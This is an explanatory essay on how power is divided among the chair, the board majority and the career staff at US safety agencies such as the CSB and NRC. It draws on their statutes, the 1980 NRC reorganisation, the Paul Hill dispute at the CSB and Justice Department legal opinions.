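# Chair, Board and Staff Authority in Independent Safety Regulators

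## What a safety board is and which powers must be divided

A safety board is a government agency led by several members who decide by vote. In the United States, the president appoints the members, normally five, with the consent of the Senate, and each serves a fixed term. One member is the chair, who presides at meetings and in most agencies also manages daily operations. A career staff of engineers, investigators, lawyers and administrators works under the members. "Board" can also mean the members as a group, which some agencies call the "commission." Disputes tend to arise over which powers belong to the chair and which to the other members, and over whom the staff should obey when the chair and the other members disagree.

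Four American agencies show how the work of safety boards varies. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates accidental chemical releases that kill or seriously injure people or substantially damage property, and publishes their causes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) says it investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and regulates civilian nuclear plants and materials. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) advises the Secretary of Energy on safety at the sites of the nuclear weapons programme. Those sites hold about 100 facilities, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

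The NRC, NTSB, DNFSB and CSB each have five seats. No political party may hold more than three seats on any of them except the CSB. Congress asked only that CSB members have technical qualifications, professional standing and knowledge of fields such as accident reconstruction or toxicology.

### Investigators and regulators

An investigative board finds out why an accident happened and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. A regulator can license companies, write binding rules, issue orders and impose penalties. Of these four agencies, only the NRC is a regulator.

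The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) added the word "nonregulatory" to its official description of itself in a rule printed in the Federal Register (2025). Its founding statute, reprinted in the agency's *Legislative Authority*, supports the label. When the CSB sends a recommendation to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the head of the EPA must answer in writing within 180 days and may reject the recommendation if the answer gives reasons. Nobody may use the CSB's findings as evidence in a suit for damages. Congress did allow the CSB to issue one kind of binding rule, which requires companies to report accidental releases, but left enforcement to the EPA.

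The DNFSB is harder to classify. Its engineers act before any accident, reviewing the design of a new facility before construction starts and monitoring the work as it is built. Yet under its statute (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023), nothing the board does or fails to do "may delay or prevent" that construction, and the Secretary of Energy remains both operator and regulator of the sites. The board can demand only information from the Secretary, through binding reporting requirements. In terms of its power over others, it therefore belongs with the investigative boards.

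This distinction affects who must be able to act quickly. A regulator may have only hours to decide whether to order a reactor shutdown, and a vote among five people can take too long. An investigative board must get people to the site before the evidence disappears, but its report can take months. The Chemical Safety Board's members have divided the agency's work accordingly in an internal rule, *Board Order 028* (2026). The chair can open an investigation and send out investigators after consulting the other members, and a majority can call the investigators back.

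If a chemical release still threatens the public, the EPA has the power to stop it, and its head can seek relief where there is "imminent and substantial endangerment". The NRC cannot leave its emergencies to another agency, and a 1980 reorganisation gave its chair authority to act for the whole commission during an emergency. The need to respond to emergencies is therefore a much stronger argument for a powerful chair at a regulator than at an investigative board.

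### The powers someone must hold

Voting is the visible part of a member's job. A good deal of power lies elsewhere, in deciding what comes to a vote and what the members know when they cast it. In any safety agency someone has to:

- set the agenda
- hire and remove senior staff
- assign the staff's work
- propose the budget and spend it
- control information
- act in an emergency
- approve reports and rules
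- speak for the agency

A board member who cannot get an item onto the agenda cannot get a vote on it. Under the CSB's current rule, the chair sets the final agenda but must include any item that a member submits in the proper form. The same rule covers votes that members cast in writing without meeting. A member can ask to move an item from a written vote to a public meeting, and the members must then take it up within 60 days.

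Senior appointments determine whom the staff will look to for direction. At the NRC, the chair picks the heads of the major units and the commission approves them. At the DNFSB, the chair needs the members' approval to appoint or remove the two most senior employees, the executive director of operations and the general counsel, and any member may suggest someone for appointment or removal. The CSB's statute has no comparable clause, so its members wrote their own, which requires a majority to approve the appointment or removal of the managing director, senior advisers and every head of a major unit. They also require a majority vote for any layoffs or change in the agency's structure.

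All four agencies give the chair the power to assign work, though the DNFSB's chair must delegate it to the executive director. This administrative power also affects policy, because an agency with limited staff cannot study every hazard. The DNFSB, for example, may employ the equivalent of at most 130 full-time people. Whoever decides which engineers study which hazard also partly decides which hazards the members will ever vote on, which is why administration and policy are so hard to keep separate.

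Congress divided spending powers more carefully at the NRC than elsewhere. Under the NRC's statute, the chair controls day-to-day spending, while the commission has the power to revise budget estimates and divide funds among major programmes. The CSB's members have agreed that their chair may commit up to $50,000, while larger commitments and the overall budget require a majority vote.

Members of the NRC and the DNFSB have a statutory right of full access to information that bears on their work. The CSB's statute has no such clause, so its members rely on the board's own order, under which they "shall be kept reasonably apprised" of what the chair and staff do on their behalf. That is a weaker promise, because someone has to judge what is reasonable. Either the chair or a majority of the board can release the CSB's records outside the agency.

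The power to approve reports and rules is the least contested, and at all four agencies it belongs to the members as a group. The CSB's order also bars the chair from delegating the approval of investigation reports or recommendations to an employee.

The NRC's chair is by law the "official spokesman" of the commission. At the CSB, the chair supervises official statements and the other members may comment on drafts, but the members must approve any formal reply to an inquiry from Congress. Individual members may talk to the press or Congress without permission if they make clear that the views are their own and don't disclose nonpublic information.

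### What the four statutes provide

Much of this detail comes from internal rules, which a later majority can rewrite. The statutes are harder to change. The table compares the statutes' core provisions on the chair, the members, the head of staff and the quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid).

| Agency | Chair | Members | Head of staff | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
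| CSB | "Chief Executive Officer"; "shall exercise the executive and administrative functions of the Board" | No clause on equal authority or access to information | No provision | No provision; the CSB sets its own by regulation |
| NRC | "principal executive officer", "governed by general policies of the Commission" | "equal responsibility and authority"; "full access to all information" | No provision in the founding section; the 1980 reorganisation puts an executive director under the chair | Three members present |
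| DNFSB | "chief executive officer", "subject to such policies as the Board may establish" | "equal responsibility and authority"; "full access to all information" | Executive director of operations, who reports to the chair and keeps members "fully and currently informed" | Three, with limited powers for the chair when there are fewer |
| NTSB | "chief executive and administrative officer", "Subject to the general policies and decisions of the Board" | Each member selects and supervises the staff of his or her own office | No provision | Three |

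In three of the four laws, Congress explicitly bound the chair to the members' policies. The CSB's law does not. It makes the chair "Chief Executive Officer" without defining the title or listing what the "executive and administrative functions" include. Randolph Moss, then acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, called the terms "decidedly vague" in his opinion on the CSB, *Division of Power and Responsibilities* (2000).

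The NTSB's chair once held office under almost the same wording, according to the revision notes in the NTSB's section of the U.S. Code. But the NTSB's 1975 law also bound its chair to "the general policies established by the Board", as Moss pointed out. When Congress created the CSB in 1990, with the NTSB as its model, it gave the CSB's chair the same title but left out that limit.

The ordinary business meaning of "chief executive" also settles little. A company's chief executive runs the firm and answers to directors who can dismiss him, but only the president can dismiss the CSB's chair. The CSB's members do have a general power to make "such procedural and administrative rules as are necessary" to the agency's work, and their order on the division of powers rests on it. A majority can therefore cite that provision to justify rules that narrow the chair's job, while a chair can cite another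 sentence of the statute to argue that Congress had already assigned that job to the chair.

The Chemical Safety Board's public summary, *Board Members*, also leaves the division of authority unclear. It makes the chair responsible for "agency administration" and the full board for "major budgeting decisions" and "general agency oversight", and each of those phrases could lead to the same dispute.

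### Quorums, removal and inspectors general

A quorum keeps one or two members of a five-member board from acting on their own. Two of five possible votes can still carry a decision at the NRC, because three members are enough for a meeting and a majority of those present decides. When seats are empty, an agency can fall below its quorum and lose some or all of its power to act. GAO reported that the DNFSB fell to two members in January 2025 and lost its quorum for the second time in two years. The CSB's quorum is also three, but if fewer than three members are in office, those who remain make up the quorum, with special limits on a member serving alone.

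For-cause removal protection allows the president to dismiss a member only for reasons stated in law. The CSB, NRC and NTSB statutes all list "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which does not include disagreement over policy. The membership and term provisions of the DNFSB's statute contain no removal clause. The protection these clauses still give depends on a 2026 court ruling on the president's removal power.

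The protection covers a member's seat but not always the chair's post. The NRC's chair serves "during the pleasure of the President", who can give the post to another member at any time, though the former chair keeps a seat and a vote. The CSB's law, by contrast, explicitly extends the protection to the chair. Where the president can replace the chair at will, moving any function from the members to the chair gives the president more influence over it.

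An inspector general audits and investigates an agency and reports to both its head and Congress. Small boards tend to share a larger agency's inspector general. The NRC's also covers the DNFSB, and the EPA's covers the CSB. In May 2026 the EPA's inspector general listed the lack of a full board among the CSB's top management challenges, according to *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026), a news item from AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists. Inspectors general can establish facts and recommend remedies, but they have no vote on the board and cannot shift powers between the chair and the members. At a board, the "head" that receives their findings may be the same members who are in conflict.

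### Four answers

People who have designed, run or studied these agencies disagree about who should be in charge. Some would have the chair manage the staff and the money while the members vote on policy. Others would let a majority of the members decide any matter it chooses, including the limits of the chair's job. A third group would give the professional staff its own authority and enough protection that neither the chair nor a majority could suppress a finding. A fourth would replace the board with a single head who answers to the president.

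## The case for a chair who runs the agency

Supporters of a strong chair argue that a group can make decisions but cannot manage a staff, because managing means constantly settling small questions about who does which job and what comes first. If five members of equal rank try to settle these together, the staff get conflicting instructions and minor matters wait for a vote. When something goes wrong, each member can blame the group. If one person runs the agency, the other members, Congress and the public know who is responsible.

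People who want the chair to run the agency often want to keep the board too. Joseph Hendrie, then the NRC's chair, defended both in an NRC letter to GAO (1979). He thought a commission was useful because it forced people with different views to compromise, and he preferred some delay in safety policy to haste. But he complained that the commissioners spent time on personnel and administration that the chair and the executive director could handle faster. Under his proposal, the commissioners would keep control of rules, licensing cases, major policy, the budget and the most senior appointments. The executive director would manage the staff full time under the chair's direction.

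### The NRC before and after Three Mile Island

Congress created the NRC in 1974 to take over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The law gave the five commissioners equal authority. A 1975 amendment made the chair the principal executive officer, with control of personnel, work assignments and spending, but left the equal-authority clause in place. None of the first three chairs tried to use the new powers, according to GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a review Congress had ordered when it set up the agency.

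The first chair had asked for the amendment without consulting his colleagues. One of them, Victor Gilinsky, told GAO that three commissioners learned of it only after the Senate passed it. He thought this had "tainted" the powers and stopped the first two chairs from using them.

The executive director was also in a weak position. He had the same rank as the office heads whose work he was supposed to coordinate, and three of them had a legal right to go straight to the commissioners. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975, his deputy struggled to get the staff offices to work together on the problems the fire had exposed.

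In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By law, the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not hand their emergency powers to one member, so the staff had to take direction from all five. Joseph Hendrie, the chairman, called this rule "preposterous". The White House fact sheet *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980) pointed out that a governor who wanted advice could not get it from any one politically accountable person with authority to speak for the NRC.

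A presidential commission on the accident recommended replacing the commissioners with a single administrator. President Jimmy Carter did not think Congress would support that and instead promised a plan to strengthen the existing agency.

### What GAO found in January 1980

GAO, then the General Accounting Office, drew on new audit work and 50 of its earlier reports, so its review covered much more than the accident. It called the NRC's performance "slow, indecisive, and cautious". It attributed some of this to the commission form but put much of the blame on the commissioners for failing to lead.

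The commissioners had set no goals for measuring the agency's performance and had never formally approved its five-year plan. Another document listed 11 objectives that were supposed to interest them, but they had discussed the status of only one, at a single meeting. The first objective was a programme to regulate high-level nuclear waste. The research office, which had to do some of the work, gave it a much lower budget priority than the office leading the programme did.

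The commissioners also left the staff to decide when the agency needed a new policy and what it should contain. They usually saw a proposal only after the staff offices had agreed on it among themselves. In June 1975, they asked for a new rule on where companies could build reactors. They rejected several drafts, and in August 1978 they set up a task force to try again, which expected to finish in about May 1980, almost five years after the request. The chair told GAO that the main cause of the delay was a basic disagreement between the commissioners and the staff over the technical approach.

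The boards that heard licensing cases and appeals had no policies to apply, so they made their own. One appeal board told the staff to document, in that case and all future ones, how they were dealing with unresolved safety problems common to many reactors. A senior official asked the commissioners how to proceed. The chair told him to talk to people and make up his own mind, and said the appeal board would tell him next time whether he had decided correctly.

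GAO considered confusion over roles the most important failing. The commissioners had not agreed on how directly they should supervise the staff. Some commissioners and office heads were unsure whether the executive director outranked the heads of the main offices. One office head thought the executive director's job was to run administration, not operations.

GAO distinguished policy, which benefits from deliberation among people with different views, from licensing, inspection and enforcement, which need firm and timely decisions. It therefore wanted the commission to take control of policy, the chair to act as a real chief executive, and the executive director to run the staff from day to day. Some commissioners objected that the chair often lacked a majority. GAO answered that this was why one official should have executive authority, since the agency still needs a manager when its members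 disagree.

GAO showed that the NRC's management was divided and its performance was poor, but it could not show how much of the poor performance came from the divided management. Four of the five original commissioners and most of the early staff had ties to the AEC. GAO thought these ties helped explain why the NRC had kept the AEC's habits, and the NRC might have kept them under a strong chair too. GAO also wanted the commissioners to keep the job of setting goals and making policy. A stronger chair could get the staff to draft a siting rule sooner, but three commissioners would still have to vote for it.

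### Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980

Carter sent his plan to Congress on 27 March 1980 and amended it on 5 May. The House rejected a resolution of disapproval on 30 May. In its final form, *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) lists the functions that stay with the commission and transfers all others to the chair.

The commission keeps policy formulation, rulemaking, and orders and adjudications, which are decisions in individual cases such as whether to grant or revoke a licence. If it is unclear whether a matter falls under one of these functions, the commission decides by majority vote. The members can therefore outvote a chair who claims that a disputed matter is merely administrative.

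The chair becomes the principal executive officer and official spokesman, and controls daily spending. He presents the budget estimate and any proposal to reorganise the major offices, and the commission decides on them. He must also develop policy planning and guidance for the commission to consider, and make sure the staff respond to the commission's requirements. The last two duties address GAO's complaint that nobody was bringing policy questions to the commissioners in time.

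Power over appointments depends on the post.

| Post | Who selects or proposes | Does the commission have to approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive director, general counsel, secretary, heads of policy evaluation and internal audit, members of the licensing and appeal panels | Chair | Yes |
| Directors of reactor regulation, materials safety, research, inspection and enforcement, and standards | Chair, after consulting the executive director | Yes |
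| Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Chair or any other member | Yes |
| Directors and staff of public affairs and congressional relations | Chair | No |
| Staff in a member's own office | That member | No |
| Most other staff | Executive director, under the chair's supervision | No |

Any member may propose a dismissal from the posts in the first two rows, but the commission must approve it. A chair therefore cannot remove a reactor safety director whom the majority wants to keep. The chair can, however, block the appointment of a director by refusing to propose the candidate.

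The executive director reports "for all matters to the Chairman". The chair must delegate daily administration, the assignment of work and most hiring to the executive director, but keeps the right to direct and supervise that work. The three office heads who used to report directly to the commissioners now report to the executive director. The general counsel, the secretary, the policy evaluation office, the internal auditor, the hearing panels and the advisory committee still report to the commission, so the members have some sources of advice outside the chair's chain of command. Any employee may also go directly to the commission or to one member if they believe the agency is not properly dealing with a critical safety problem.

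In an emergency involving a particular plant or particular nuclear materials, the chair takes over all the commission's powers to respond. He can declare the emergency, issue orders, set specific policies and advise the public without a vote. He must follow the commission's policy guidelines, keep the members informed as far as conditions allow, and give them a complete report afterwards. He may delegate the power to another member or to the staff. Both Hendrie and GAO supported giving the chair emergency authority. This authority is the part of the plan that best fits the argument for a single manager, and the commission can still review the chair's actions later.

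The chair, and the executive director acting through the chair, must keep the commission "fully and currently informed about matters within its functions". The chair still has a good deal of control over what the members learn, because the duty covers only the commission's own functions and the executive director informs the members through the chair. Three decades later, commissioners accused Chairman Gregory Jaczko of withholding information from them.

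### The commissioners' objections

Two commissioners had attacked the idea of a stronger chair before Carter announced any details. In letters to GAO in November 1979, Peter Bradford and Victor Gilinsky wrote that the chair already had enough power whenever a majority agreed with him. Bradford thought that letting a chair who was in the minority manage the agency as he saw fit would make "a mockery of collegial decisionmaking". Gilinsky warned that giving the chair more power would take the agency in a direction most members had not chosen.

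Bradford also disputed the diagnosis that the NRC had lacked leadership before the accident. In his account, it had worked efficiently towards the wrong goal, licensing as many plants as the public would tolerate. Long proceedings and open disagreement among commissioners gave an appearance of diversity, while proposals for serious change were delayed or sidetracked. If he was right, a chair with more control could have made the agency better at licensing plants without making the plants safer.

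Another commissioner, John Ahearne, agreed with GAO that the chair was too weak but doubted that the members could fix this themselves. The equal-authority clause gave each of them a legal basis for resisting, and he expected "heated dissent" if a chair tried to take charge under the existing law. He preferred a single head for the agency but, failing that, wanted Congress to give the chair clear authority.

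At Senate hearings on Carter's first version, a majority of the commissioners opposed parts of it and suggested that a strong executive director manage the agency instead. They objected that only the chair could propose people for key posts, and that he could appoint the executive director and four of the six main office directors without their approval. Several also feared that the chair could withhold information from them and that they would be unable to hold him to account.

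J. Dexter Peach, who directed GAO's energy work, answered them in April. In *Statement of J. Dexter Peach* (1980), he accepted the objections on appointments. He wanted all the members to have a say in nominations and the commission to approve the executive director and all six office directors. He was less worried about the members' access to information. He reasoned that because the commission would still decide on rules, licences and penalties, its members must have a right to everything in the agency that bore on those decisions. Much of the NRC's correspondence was public anyway, and the commission could use its internal auditor to check on the chair.

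Peach admitted that a chair might deliberately keep material out of the official files, but said this risk "has always existed and always will". Any agency faces that risk, but his reply does not answer the commissioners' point, because a chair who supervises the executive director, and through him most of the staff, has more opportunity to withhold information than a chair who is one of five equal supervisors.

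The amendments of 5 May met several of these objections. Carter gave the commission approval over the executive director and three more office directors, and let any member propose people for the advisory committee. He added the duty to keep the commission informed and the rule that a majority decides doubtful cases. He also let every employee take safety concerns directly to the members, a right the March text had given only to the heads of units. But the executive director still reported to the chair, and only the chair could nominate people for the top staff posts.

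The White House denied that it was indirectly creating a single administrator, arguing that the chair would have to work within the commission's policies. The final text supports that argument better than the first one did. It also partly answers Bradford's objection, because a chair in the minority has to follow the majority's policies. The chair can still choose how to carry them out, and which nominees and draft policies to put before the members.

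### Should a chair discipline other members?

In 2018 the EPA's inspector general, Arthur Elkins, went further, writing that the CSB's chair "lacks authority to hold board members accountable", according to Government Executive's *Chemical Safety Board Chair Needs Broader Authority, IG Says* (2018). He listed this among the management challenges at the agency, which had about 40 staff and a history of disputes over the chair's powers. CSB staff told his auditors they planned to add ways to enforce the agency's internal policies. Elkins wanted the CSB to strengthen those policies and, because the president appoints the members as well as the chair, to ask Congress to change the law.

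Jordan Barab, who had worked at the CSB for four years and later helped to run the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, published a sharp reply. Barab (2018), in *Inspector General issues bizarre chemical safety board report*, went through the four kinds of behaviour that Elkins had cited:

- A member had sent messages about CSB news coverage to outsiders, including a union worker and a reporter.
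- A member had tried to post material on the CSB's website without going through the responsible staff.
- A member had commented independently on a rule that the EPA was proposing, and the EPA had made the comments public.
- Someone had leaked the CSB's budget request, and some managers believed it was a member.

Barab thought it would be ludicrous to make members get the chair's permission before talking to outsiders. He disclosed that he had been indirectly involved in the third episode. By his account, board member Rick Engler had sent him and officials at OSHA and the EPA a published study of the costs and benefits of refinery safety rules. EPA staff then put the study in the public file for their own rule. Both Engler and the board told the EPA that the study was not the CSB's official position. Barab also objected that Elkins had offered no evidence about the leak beyond what some managers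 believed.

Barab objected mainly to the remedy. A chair with power to correct "inappropriate" behaviour would also decide what counted as inappropriate, and could use that power to control who the members talked to and what they said. Congress had created a board of five to get a range of opinions. He thought the president's power to remove a member for cause already covered serious misconduct.

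Removal is poorly suited to smaller problems, though. A member who blurs the line between a personal view and the agency's position can do some damage without giving a president grounds for dismissal. A president may also take little interest in how well a small board works. By 2018 the White House had proposed abolishing the CSB in two successive budgets, so members could hardly count on it to settle their disputes. Elkins was right that the law provided almost no remedy between a complaint and a dismissal.

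Giving the chair the power to discipline members is still a bad way to fill that gap. The case for a chief executive rests on the staff's need for one set of instructions, but board members are there to exercise their own judgement. If the chair can punish them, they have a reason to vote with the chair. They hold the same presidential appointment as the chair, and it does not make them the chair's subordinates. The power also would not help when the chair misbehaves. Elkins's own account of the CSB's history included complaints of abuse by chairs as well as by members.

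Even the 1980 plan, which greatly strengthened the NRC's chair, did not put the other commissioners under him. They run their own offices, and the chair answers to them for how he manages the staff. A majority of a board can limit what members do by adopting rules that apply to the chair too, as the CSB's members have since done for public statements. The members can also vote to tell another agency that a colleague's comments are not the board's position. The leaked budget was the most serious of the four allegations, but the first step was to find out who had leaked it, and an inspector general can do that without the chair getting any new power.

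## The case for rule by the board's majority

Supporters of majority rule argue that Congress put boards in charge of safety agencies, rather than single administrators, because it wanted several people to consider a decision before the agency acts. If the chair alone can spend the money, direct the staff and choose the agency's projects, the other members vote only at the end, when earlier choices have already shaped the result. Supporters therefore want a majority to be able to take up anything that affects the agency's work, including the limits of the chair's role.

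Todd Phillips's *Commission Chairs* (2023), a study of 82 federal boards and commissions, lists the usual reasons for putting a group in charge of an agency. Members have to give reasons to persuade one another, and they notice each other's mistakes. An industry that wants to control the agency has to win over a majority. These advantages depend on the other members having some say over what the chair does.

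Phillips doubts that groups make better decisions than individuals. He points out that on a board of three progressives and two conservatives, the three can settle everything among themselves, and people who already agree may push one another to extremes. He still wants the members to be able to overrule the chair, because Congress gave chairs executive powers to make agencies efficient and meant to leave policy to the majority. The case for majority rule can therefore rest on what Congress intended, even if groups are no wiser than individuals, though Congress can choose a different arrangement.

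Another argument comes from the Constitution. *The Chairman or the Board*, an article on appointments, argues that the head of a board-led agency is the whole board acting jointly. On that view, the board must direct all appointments and removals of subordinate officers, and laws that let a chair make appointments alone are constitutionally doubtful.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) set out the fullest official case for majority rule in June 2000, after a dispute at the Chemical Safety Board.

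### The dispute between Paul Hill and the other members

The CSB began work in January 1998 with Paul Hill as its first chair. By 1999 the fifth board seat was empty and Hill was at odds with the three other members, Gerald Poje, Andrea Kidd Taylor and Irv Rosenthal. The three essentially accused him of running the agency as an autocracy, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Chem board back on track*.

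The dispute was largely about money. The members asked for contract files to find out what the agency had bought, and a board directive later recorded that Hill and his chief operating officer had not complied. Hill denied withholding the files, according to GAO's *Chemical Safety Board* (2000). In October 1999, without consulting the other members, he asked Congress for $16 million for fiscal year 2001, twice the existing budget. They wrote to the appropriations committees on 16 November asking them to disregard the request.

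The members had already asked the agency's general counsel, Christopher Warner, for a legal opinion. He concluded in August that the chair prepares the budget request but the full board must approve it before it leaves the agency. He also thought the chair handles contracts, subject to the other members' oversight. The members accepted his opinion in October, while Hill asked for further legal clarification. Both sides then took the question to OLC and promised to accept its answer.

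Hill claimed "complete authority over all aspects" of the agency, apart from three matters that needed a vote of the members:

- investigation reports
- recommendations to the head of the EPA and the Secretary of Labor
- regulations for publication in the Federal Register

The other members agreed that the chair ran the agency from day to day and had wide discretion where they had set no policy. But they claimed the right to set policy and to decide, within reason, whether a matter was administrative or belonged to the board.

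On 9 December the CSB held its first public meeting, which Hill had resisted. He was on leave and did not attend, nor did the chief operating officer, to whom he had delegated his authority. Rosenthal told the meeting that the dispute was affecting the staff's work, according to EHS Today's *CSB Chair Misses First Public Meeting* (1999). The members released a letter from Senator Frank Lautenberg, who had helped draft the CSB's statute. He believed Congress had meant the whole board to direct and approve the chair's executive work.

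Hill gave up the chair on 12 January 2000 but stayed on the board, and the fighting continued. In April Christopher Bond, the senator in charge of the CSB's funding, said he would call for disbanding the agency unless the members settled their differences and finished more investigations, as EHS Today's *Chemical Safety Board May Face Extinction* reported. In May the three members asked the president to remove Hill from the board. OLC gave its answer on 26 June, more than five months after Hill stepped down as chair. He resigned from the board that October, according to EHS Today's *Paul Hill Resigns from Chemical Safety Board* (2000).

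GAO's review partly supports the members. Until the end of 1999, they did not review or approve contracts. The CSB had committed about $4.7 million to 13 large contracts and agreements, with $2.4 million going to information technology and only $1.4 million to support for investigations. It had a $636,000 database that it was not using and might never use. It had also paid about $326,000 for a study of pressure relief systems, though neither the members nor the safety staff had reviewed the proposal. Review by the members might have saved some of this money.

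Most of these judgements about value, however, came from officials of the board that had replaced Hill's management. GAO also found little improvement in the agency's main work after the members took over. By mid-2000 the CSB had not opened an investigation since March 1999 and had finished only one report in that time. The members had inherited a backlog, and 10 of the 18 posts planned for the investigations office were empty, so six months was too short a test of majority rule.

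### How OLC reached its answer

The Justice Department's *Division of Powers and Responsibilities* (2000), signed by Randolph Moss, calls the statute's phrase "executive and administrative functions" vague but still meaningful. In ordinary English, to execute or administer something is to carry out what someone has decided. The rest of the statute sets out the board's substantive work, such as investigating accidents and reporting on them. The paper concludes that the chair carries out the board's decisions and cannot make those decisions alone unless the board delegates them or goes along with what the chair does.

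The members' power to write procedural and administrative rules supported this reading. Moss thought this power covered rules on voting and delegation, which the chair would have to carry out.

He then turned to the Senate report on the 1990 law. The report gave the chair authority to direct the staff's work and assignments, but its next sentence made his executive work "subject to oversight by the Board as a whole". It also said that the board could delegate responsibilities to the chair or another member, but that Hill's three kinds of vote required a majority of the full board: issuing a report on the cause of an accident, making a recommendation to a federal agency and issuing a rule.

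Hill treated those three items as a complete list of the board's powers, but Moss read them as the powers the board could not delegate. A board can delegate only powers it has, so permission to delegate all the others implied that the board held them too. This is the most persuasive step in the opinion, although it relies on a committee's report rather than on words Congress enacted.

Hill also argued that presidents' reorganisation plans had repeatedly divided powers in the way he described. Moss, who had reviewed the plans only briefly, saw no such pattern and thought they were generally meant to make housekeeping more efficient. The NRC's 1980 plan is closer to Hill's model than Moss's view suggests, though it left policy and all doubtful cases to the commission's majority.

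### The comparison with a company

Neither the statute nor the Senate report specified where the board's oversight ended. Moss therefore relied on the general law of corporations, under which the majority of a deliberative body rules. OLC had used the principle before. In 1981 it told another federal board that a majority could call an extra meeting even though no rule provided for one. It had also advised two boards that they could do business without a properly appointed chair.

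Moss also used corporate law to answer the argument Hill based on his title of chief executive officer. A company's directors have the final authority to manage its business, and its chief executive is their subordinate. Most of the chief executive's powers come from the directors' resolutions, the by-laws and the company's customs. He may gain more if the directors don't object when he acts, but they still have final authority. Moss found nothing in the CSB's law to suggest that Congress had used the title in a different sense.

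The comparison with a company is weaker than Moss allowed, partly because the CSB's members cannot dismiss their chair. A chief executive also gets much of his authority from the directors, whereas Congress gave the CSB's chair his executive functions, and a board cannot cancel a statute by resolution. Moss accepted part of this point when he wrote that the chair has some managerial autonomy that the board may not invade. The company model helps to explain why a majority should settle a dispute over the boundary between the chair's authority and the board's, but it does little to show where that boundary lies.

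Hill also compared the CSB with the NTSB, its model. The NTSB's chair had wide authority in practice, and Hill thought he should have the same. Moss replied that much of that authority came from delegation and long custom. The NTSB's members had allowed it to develop, and the CSB's members were free to decide whether to do the same. If Congress had wanted the CSB to copy the NTSB's working arrangements, Moss argued, it could have written them into the law.

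When Congress wrote the CSB's law, it left out the NTSB's rule binding the chair to the board's policies, but it also left out the NTSB's list of the chair's powers over personnel, the distribution of work and spending. A supporter of Hill could answer that Congress dropped the rule to free the CSB's chair from the members, a possibility Moss did not discuss. Because Congress dropped the express powers too, the omissions do not clearly favour either side.

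### The rule and its limits

Moss concluded that when the chair and the board disagree about who controls a matter, the board's decision stands unless it is "arbitrary or unreasonable". The members have to prove only that their reading of the statute is reasonable, not that it is the best one, so most close cases will go to the majority.

The chair still runs the agency day to day and carries out the board's policies. Moss warned the members against trying to deal with every small administrative problem. He thought some daily matters might have so little to do with the board's legal duties that the members could not properly take them up. But he wrote that a "seemingly mundane" matter could affect those duties, and that the board could then address it in ways suited to a body that makes policy and rules.

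Moss declined to apply these principles to particular areas of management. Warner's memorandum had covered such areas one by one, and Moss neither endorsed nor questioned its specific conclusions. He therefore did not rule on the budget request or the contract files that had started the dispute. The members could cite his general rule in support of their position on both, but they still had to work out the details themselves.

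### When there is no chair

The CSB went more than two years without a chair after Hill gave up the post. Its members asked the Justice Department's OLC whether they could give the chair's executive and administrative powers to one member. In *Authority of the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board to Delegate Power* (2002), Jay Bybee, then head of OLC, answered that they could, as long as they did not call that member "Acting Chairperson".

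Bybee reasoned that when the chair's post is empty, a decision the chair could normally make alone becomes the board's concern if it might otherwise go unmade. The members can do the work together, divide it among themselves or give it all to one member. They can also delegate to the staff anything the law allows staff to do.

The title was a different matter because only the president can appoint a chair, normally with the Senate's consent. Bybee thought that a board that named an acting chair would confer some of the office's status and might cast doubt on the president's own power to fill it temporarily. A member who runs the agency under a delegation may do everything the chair did, but holds the job by the board's vote. In this respect, the arrangement resembles a company's more closely than the one Congress wrote does. It still needs a board with several members, and the CSB later had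 only one.

### An invented dispute

In a hypothetical case, the CSB has three members in office and has spent a year investigating a refinery explosion. Two months before the report is due, the chair moves the lead investigator to a new case. The other two members object.

Under Moss's rule, the other two members can decide, as a majority of the three-member board, that this staff move is the board's concern if they have a reasonable ground for saying it affects the board's duties. They have one, because the board must report the cause of the explosion and is about to lose the person who knows the evidence best. The chair can argue that assigning staff is ordinary administration and that the Senate report gave him that job, but the other two do not have to show that staffing in general belongs to the board. If they had demanded a vote on every assignment in the agency, the chair could fairly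 have called that unreasonable.

It is less clear what the majority can order. It could probably adopt a rule that no lead investigator may leave a case in its last three months without a vote, because that would be a general policy. An order returning one named employee to one case looks more like management. The chair could argue that it infringes on the autonomy the statute gives him, and Moss did not say how to settle that argument.

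The investigator also needs to know what to do when the chair has told her to start the new case and the board has voted that she should stay on the old one. If she has to follow the board only when its decision is reasonable, she must judge that for herself while working for managers who answer to the chair. The chair might also prevent a valid vote by refusing to take part, because the CSB's quorum is three when three members are in office.

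### The danger of micromanagement

A board majority that sets the limits of its own authority can keep extending them. Moss's limit is hard to apply at a very small agency, where almost any decision about staff or money affects an investigation. In January 2000, when the CSB had fewer than 30 people, its members began requiring a majority vote on every contract above $10,000. They put one member in charge of spending, with power to authorise contracts between $2,500 and $10,000, and gave individual members other management duties such as personnel. Joseph Hendrie had wanted to take this kind of work away from the NRC's commissioners.

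The members adopted these rules because the CSB had no chair to do the work and they had just found several contracts of doubtful value. They could also relax the rules later by another vote, and the CSB's current limit on what the chair may commit alone is five times as high. Members have good reason to leave small purchases to someone else, since they have investigations to finish.

That reason is less reliable during a feud, when members can fight over even a small purchase. One member admitted to GAO that the conflict with Hill was taking time away from managing the agency. Still, a majority has to agree before it can interfere, and it can reverse its own mistakes. If a chair with the powers Hill claimed made a mistake, the other members could only complain to the president or Congress.

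### The lack of an enforcer

The more serious objection is that nobody has the job of making a chair obey the majority. Hill and his colleagues had promised to accept OLC's answer, but OLC does not supervise the agencies it advises. Phillips found that courts have enforced only the majority-rule and quorum requirements for an agency's final actions, which would not cover reassigning an investigator.

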